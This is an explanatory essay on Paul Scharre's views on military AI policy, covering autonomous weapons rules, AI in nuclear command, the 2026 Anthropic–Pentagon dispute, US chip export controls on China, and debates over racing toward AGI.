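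The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, even ones that attack people. It requires a panel of senior officials to approve many of them before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military has an urgent need.

"Appropriate" has no clear definition. This vagueness has some advantages, since a rule strict enough for a drone that hunts people could make a ship's missile defences useless. But it also leaves the Pentagon to judge its own weapons under a policy it can rewrite. Congress has so far asked mainly for information. The defence policy law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and the following year's law requires annual reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

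*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 requiring the Pentagon to revise the directive.

### A ban or narrower rules

*Army of None* weighs four kinds of international restraint:

- a ban on all fully autonomous weapons
- a ban only on those that target people
- "rules of the road" for how autonomous systems behave around one another
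- a general principle that people must exercise judgement over the use of force

Scharre doubts that a complete ban on autonomous weapons would work. He finds from earlier attempts to ban weapons that success depends largely on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is and how many countries have to cooperate. Autonomous weapons may be very useful, many countries could build them, and a software change could turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as a ban on targeting people. Militaries would give up less under that ban, because they need machine speed mostly against missiles and other machines. He wants governments to start by agreeing on which decisions in war need a person, because that answer would not go out of date with each new technology.

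Supporters of a treaty say time is short. In August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric, who head the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that the world was close to crossing a moral line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The ICRC argues for acting before the weapons spread, as governments did when they banned blinding lasers. Scharre's test suggests that ban was easier because armies could do without blinding lasers, whereas they may feel they need faster drones.

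Autonomous weapons may already have killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said that AI had identified the targets. He also reports that autonomous weapons killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and he argues that the law of war, which governs human decisions, does not properly cover such killings. In December 2025, Scharre expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. The uses have been isolated, as he expected, but the first apparently took place before he made that forecast.

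The joint appeal comes close to some of the narrower options in Scharre's book. It asks for a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions and "stops short of calling for a blanket ban", as the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes.

They differ more over whether countries would keep their word. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a weapon's autonomy is in its software, which no military will show to a rival. Scharre has also heard proposals for a speed limit on war and says he does not know how one would work. Yet he accepts that some promises are worth making without inspections. The United States gave up biological weapons because it considered them too dangerous to use, even though other countries may have kept small secret programmes. Whether that reasoning extends to autonomous weapons depends on how much of an advantage they give, which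 may differ between a missile defence system and a drone that hunts infantry.

Governments were due to decide in Geneva in November 2026 whether to negotiate a treaty, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz.

### AI and nuclear weapons

Scharre is much firmer about nuclear weapons. When 80,000 Hours asked which single binding agreement on AI in nuclear command he would choose, he said people should keep control over decisions to use the weapons. He still sees good uses for AI in nuclear operations, such as tracking mobile missile launchers or giving leaders more time to decide. In a 2024 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, he and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities and risks.

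Nuclear forces must always work when the president gives a valid order and never without one. Safeguards against an accidental launch can make an authorised launch less reliable. Scharre thinks AI could help militaries meet both requirements if they use it well.

Scharre illustrates his main warning with an incident from September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who received the alert, knew the system was new and might be faulty. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

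His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models might reason much as Petrov did. Scharre agreed, but asked how reliably they would do so. Nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack, or a way to test a system against one. The Soviet Union also had a system called VRYAN, which estimated the chance of an American attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. The KGB rewarded its agents for sending reports, so they filled the system with worthless data.

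Scharre would rather use AI to look for evidence that an alarm is false, and he would deliberately bias it towards finding mistakes. The risk is that it might convince leaders that a real warning is false. A country whose weapons can survive a first strike can accept that risk more easily than one that must launch its weapons at once or lose them.

In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that people must control nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) call this agreement "a valuable first step" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. Britain and France have made similar statements, and Scharre would like Russia to join them. He and Depp also find that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence and office work.

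In testimony to Congress in March 2024, Scharre answered a question from Senator Reed about nuclear competition among the United States, Russia and China. He spoke of China's build-up, Russia's greater reliance on nuclear threats, and "emerging technologies" in space and elsewhere, but did not mention AI or human control. He asked for more investment, more war games and new thinking about how to respond if an enemy used a nuclear weapon to end a war on its own terms.

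### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, fought publicly over limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

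On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. A district court blocked these measures on 26 March, but an appeals court ruling on 8 April removed that protection, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

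Broadband Breakfast's *Technology, National Security Leaders Say Anthropic and Trump’s ‘Messy Public Breakup’* (2026) reported that Scharre called the designation "retribution" at a CNAS event on 10 March. He said the measure was meant to stop the military from using foreign technology that might allow spying or sabotage, and that the government had used it against the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. He also pointed out that the United States went to war with Iran within 24 hours and used Anthropic's tools to plan operations. He asked why the military was relying on Claude if it was too dangerous to use.

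The contradiction is strong evidence against the claim that Claude itself was a threat. It is weaker evidence against another worry inside the Pentagon, that a supplier might object to a particular operation. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the dispute followed an argument over Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Missile defence is the clearest case in which Scharre accepts that machines may have to fire by themselves. But the Pentagon could have addressed either concern by buying from another company, without trying to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor.

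CNAS (2026) describes the dispute as one over who decides how the military uses AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the dispute as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons.

Scharre also described current uses of the models in Odd Lots' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a podcast interview. In the war with Iran, they helped analysts search intelligence and match targets with aircraft and munitions. People still chose the targets, though Scharre acknowledged that they might come to approve the machine's suggestions without much thought. The interview also attributed a mistaken strike on a school to outdated targeting data, another case, like the Patriot's, in which people acted on bad information.

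### The defence policy bill for 2027

Congress has begun to consider firmer rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the fiscal 2027 bill on 10 June 2026, with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang, the section would require:

- ways for operators to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down
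- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of how the system selected its targets
- realistic testing against enemies who adapt
- a database of failures and near misses

It would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, much as Scharre recommends. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, though Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban in a separate bill.

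The committee supports autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But its demands for supervision and a way to shut systems down could be stricter than those in the current directive. A drone that searches for targets beyond radio range or under heavy jamming would have trouble meeting them. The testing rules may also be hard to carry out because the administration has proposed cutting the responsible office's budget by two-thirds.

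The House committee approved its own version in early June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. That version requires the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves far more detail to the department. If the House approach prevails, the Pentagon will still decide what "appropriate" means. The Center for American Progress made its call for limits on 22 October, while the bill was still before Congress.

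## China, computing power and the risks of advanced AI

Scharre thinks militaries will hand decisions to machines largely because they fear a rival will do it first, and the rival he usually means is China. In *Four Battlegrounds*, he describes the contests over data, compute, talent and institutions that would put one country ahead of another in AI. He thinks compute is the one of these that a government can most easily deny to others.

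### The four contests

| Contest | How it turns into power | Who led in 2023, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Data | AI systems learn from examples, so good data on a task makes a system better at it | Roughly even |
| Compute | More calculation lets a developer train larger models on more data | The United States and its allies, by a wide margin |
| Talent | A small number of skilled people turn data and chips into working systems | The United States, because it attracts researchers from abroad |
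| Institutions | Companies, agencies and armed forces have to put the technology to use | Unsettled: American companies were strong, but the Pentagon was slow |

In January 2018 Scharre told a House subcommittee that China's internet users gave its companies an advantage in data. By 2023 he had largely dropped that view. American platforms have users all over the world, and Facebook and YouTube each have more than two billion, well above WeChat, China's main messaging service. Data also helps mostly with the task it comes from, so millions of shopping records won't help a system recognise a submarine.

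The American lead in talent depends on immigration. Many of China's best AI students went to the United States for graduate school, and most of those who earned doctorates there stayed. The United States could lose that advantage through its own visa policy.

Institutions are the hardest of the four to measure, but Scharre gives them great weight. In March 2024 he told Senator King that "what matters most is finding the best ways of using the technology", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that nobody at the national level was looking at the technology competition with China as a whole.

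Computing power differs from data, algorithms and researchers because it depends on physical hardware. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm in seconds, and researchers publish their work and change jobs. Advanced chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. American companies design most of the leading AI chips and supply other essential tools to the factories, so the US government can restrict even chips made abroad. The concentration of factories in Taiwan is also a danger to the United States, because they are about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

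### What chip controls can achieve

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The Netherlands and Japan later added controls on chipmaking tools. The chip rules are meant to work quickly by leaving Chinese developers with fewer and weaker chips, so that each training run costs more or takes longer and they can test fewer ideas. The tool rules work more slowly and are meant to stop Chinese factories from replacing the missing chips.

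In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a March 2024 CNAS report, Scharre projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, companies could train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, with about 1,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Because better algorithms get more out of each calculation, the effective increase could be a million times. He thought private companies could pay for this growth.

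Scharre estimated that by 2027 a Chinese developer limited to the older chips that the rules still allowed would face training costs about ten times higher, assuming the United States kept its limits unchanged and nobody got around them. But he also estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes a little over three doublings, or about 28 months, after which the developer with old chips could match the earlier frontier model for the same money. This fits his estimate that restricted developers would run two to three years behind.

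Even perfect controls, then, would only briefly delay China from gaining any particular ability. China would remain behind as the leading models improved, and the value of that lag depends on how much more useful the newest models are than those from two years earlier.

### Where the controls leak

The controls have been far from perfect. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for CNAS that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because little is known about the trade.

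Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet without importing them. The Commerce Department targeted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses such access entirely. If that is right, rented chips have been one of the larger gaps in US export controls.

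Efficiency is harder to regulate than access to chips. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version weakened for the Chinese market. It put the cost of the final run at under $6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so the result is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed, though many people took it as proof that controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money.

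Developers can save still more through distillation, in which they send another developer's model large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a selection of its work on China's AI, includes a report by Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum on Chinese developers who distill American models without permission. Remler and Hayum connect the practice to the chip controls, which have left China short of compute.

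China is also building its own chips, mainly through Huawei. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS support controls on both chips and chipmaking tools, but argue that controls on tools offer more lasting leverage because they limit what China can produce for years to come.

The US government opened one gap in its chip controls itself when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. Egan and James Sanders warned that such sales threaten a key American advantage. US policy in late 2026 therefore makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent advanced chips abroad while letting it buy some at home. The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence policy law.

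At the March 2024 hearing, Senator Deb Fischer asked Scharre about sanctions. He said China's banks were vulnerable, that Beijing knew this and was working to reduce the danger, and that the United States should think about how to "sustain those vulnerabilities". Nobody raised chip controls, but they present a similar problem, made more acute because they are already in use. The longer they remain in place, the more reason China has to build an industry that doesn't need American technology. The case for them is strongest if the next few years of AI development matter more than the following twenty.

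### The "crown jewels"

When Senator Kelly asked how AI should fit into national strategy, Scharre said that besides adopting AI quickly in the military, the United States needed to look at "protecting the crown jewels of U.S. AI advantage". He said it was giving its advantages "for free to China", and that American technology reached China within 18 to 24 months, partly because developers had released their best models openly.

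He did not explain how to protect the crown jewels, and Kelly's time had run out. It could mean guarding model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, restricting open release, or limiting China's access to chips. Guarding weights costs a company some money and makes its work less convenient, while limiting open release would affect thousands of researchers and small firms who have nothing to do with China.

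His account of open release was also a little too strong for the time. The leading American models in March 2024, including GPT-4, were closed. Meta's open Llama models were good but behind them, so the models China could download for free were mostly not the best American ones.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and some months behind the American frontier. That delay is much shorter than 18 to 24 months, which supports Scharre's worry about how fast the technology spreads. It gives less support to his explanation, which is that American companies release their models openly. That cannot have been the main cause, because the gap shrank even though the leading American developers mostly keep their weights closed. Distillation, published research, rented and smuggled chips, and the skill of Chinese researchers are all more likely causes. The short delay doesn't refute his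 projection of two to three years, because that projection assumed nobody would get around the controls.

American companies can now download Chinese models, too. In May, CNAS (2026) recommended that the government assess the security risks of Chinese models in the American market and limit Chinese firms' access where those risks justify it. It also recommended that the government encourage safe American open-weight models, because demand for them is considerable and leaving the market to China has drawbacks. This second recommendation is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Scharre's advice to Kelly. If the United States restricts access to all its good models, people elsewhere will build on Chinese ones.

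Beijing may also be reconsidering how freely it shares its own AI technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and CNAS interpreted the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so the change may be small.

### Does the best model decide the contest?

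Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023 that analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology and too little to who spreads it through a whole economy. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and the countries whose ordinary firms learned to use them gained the most. Ding thought China was weak at spreading technology. Its businesses had been slow to adopt tools such as cloud computing, and it had far fewer universities than the United States that could train AI engineers to a decent standard.

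If Ding is right, China could match the best American model and still fall behind. Chip controls would then matter less than engineering courses and help for small firms. Scharre is closer to Ding's view than his remarks about crown jewels suggest. The contest over institutions he describes is largely about adoption, and he repeatedly complains that the Pentagon fails to use what companies have already invented.

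The weakness that Ding described may not last. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at CNAS, says Beijing has been "really pushing this diffusion agenda", and free Chinese models make it cheaper for firms to adopt AI. But a government push does not guarantee adoption, and China has a long record of setting ambitious targets that local officials meet only on paper.

Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress in 2026 that the United States and China are competing along several dimensions. On that view, a single ranking can mislead, because a country may lead in frontier models but trail in robots or everyday use. Sebastian Mallaby similarly said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy.

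Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly AI will keep improving. If progress is gradual, a lead of a few months in models matters little, and adoption decides the competition. If a very advanced system could speed up the research that produces its successor, a few months might grow into a lead that nobody can close, and the case for protecting compute becomes much stronger. Ding's history of electricity can't settle this question, because electricity never contributed to its own improvement in the way that AI now helps to develop AI.

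### Unreliable systems, misuse and haste

Scharre's concern about safety starts with machines that work well in tests but fail when conditions change. *Four Battlegrounds* describes a robot that DARPA trained to detect approaching people, using several days of recordings of Marines walking about. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A person would have spotted them at once, but the system had learned only what walking Marines look like.

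Models have become far more capable since then, and a current one would probably not be fooled by the cardboard box. The harder problem is that a wartime enemy will still look for weaknesses the developers did not think of, and has every reason to keep them secret until it needs to use them.

In March 2024, Scharre and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand discussed the misuse of AI. She described an enemy using AI during an election to make a candidate appear to say things they never said, and said that none of the intelligence chiefs she had questioned the day before had a plan for such an attack. Scharre called cyberattacks and disinformation "warning shots". He asked for government cybersecurity standards for industry, and for watermarks and labels on AI-generated content online. He also wanted a law requiring people to disclose their use of bots, as California does, and a crackdown on foreign disinformation.

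Labels would help with companies and campaigns that obey the law. The foreign government in Gillibrand's example would leave them off, and someone running an open-weight model can often remove a watermark. Only the crackdown dealt with her case directly, and he gave no details. California's law is also narrower than the one he seemed to want, since it covers only bots that mislead people to sell them something or influence their vote.

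Scharre's March 2024 report discussed more powerful models and the idea of regulating them by the amount of computation used to train them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had done this by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A regulator can check that number before anyone knows what a model can do. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scharre reported, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations takes about 10^25 some 28 months later. To keep catching a dangerous ability, a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold, until it covers a great many developers. If the regulator instead keeps raising the threshold to cover only the few largest companies, other developers can train models with that ability without having to report them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

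Scharre also expected the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability to fall about a thousandfold in five years. Regulating the biggest developers could therefore delay but not prevent the spread of a dangerous ability, which would allow time to prepare for it.

Haste makes each of these dangers worse. In *Killer Apps*, a 2019 article in Foreign Affairs, Scharre argued that the real danger was that belief in a race would lead all countries to field unsafe systems, not that any one of them would fall behind in AI. Testing takes time, and a military that expects its rival to skip it will be tempted to do the same.

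### AGI and the objection about racing

CNAS published Scharre's report *The AGI Moment* on 21 September 2026. He begins by saying that the age of AI has arrived, that its meaning is not yet clear, and that general-purpose AI is moving towards human-level performance. In 2015 he called machine intelligence "brittle", but general systems have since become central to his subject.

His institution, CNAS, has also changed its approach to AGI. In December 2025 an article in The Dispatch (2025), which CNAS also posted, called for humility because nobody knew whether AGI was possible. By August 2026, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes was examining how AGI would affect the rivalry with China, without trying to judge whether or when it would arrive.

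Scharre warns that racing makes countries careless, but he also tells Congress to hurry because of China. This position becomes more awkward as AGI seems nearer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), argues that an all-out race to AGI is itself a serious danger to American security, driven by the expectation that whoever gets there first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The paper proposes instead making the country resilient enough that it need not panic if a rival moves ahead. Speakers at a forum in the Capitol in September 2025 also cautioned against treating the competition with China as a simple race, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

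Scharre has answered parts of this objection. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that military AI competition is not an arms race in the usual sense, because military AI takes up only a small share of defence spending. He accepted that competition could still push countries to cut corners on safety, and that each side's efforts to protect itself could leave both worse off. In March 2024 he gave Senator Tom Cotton a more traditional answer, saying that the best way to reduce the risk of war with China was to invest now in deterrence.

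Deterrence is a good argument for missiles and for drones that work, but a poor one for a system that nobody has tested properly. A weapon that may fail or attack the wrong target deters less and adds a new way for a war to start. Scharre knows this and has written about it for years, but he said little in his testimony about the risks of rushing.

Chip controls are a possible solution, because a country with a secure lead can use some of that time for testing. That works only if American developers choose to do so, and they are also racing one another. A lead of some months leaves them little time for testing.

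Scharre's colleague Remler wants policymakers to measure the dangers of Chinese models directly instead of thinking in terms of an "AI race", since a model that can help with a serious cyberattack is dangerous even if an American one is better. He and Stokes, another colleague, also urged President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI, according to CNAS. They think the two governments could agree on measures to prevent accidents without placing unrealistic limits on military technology.
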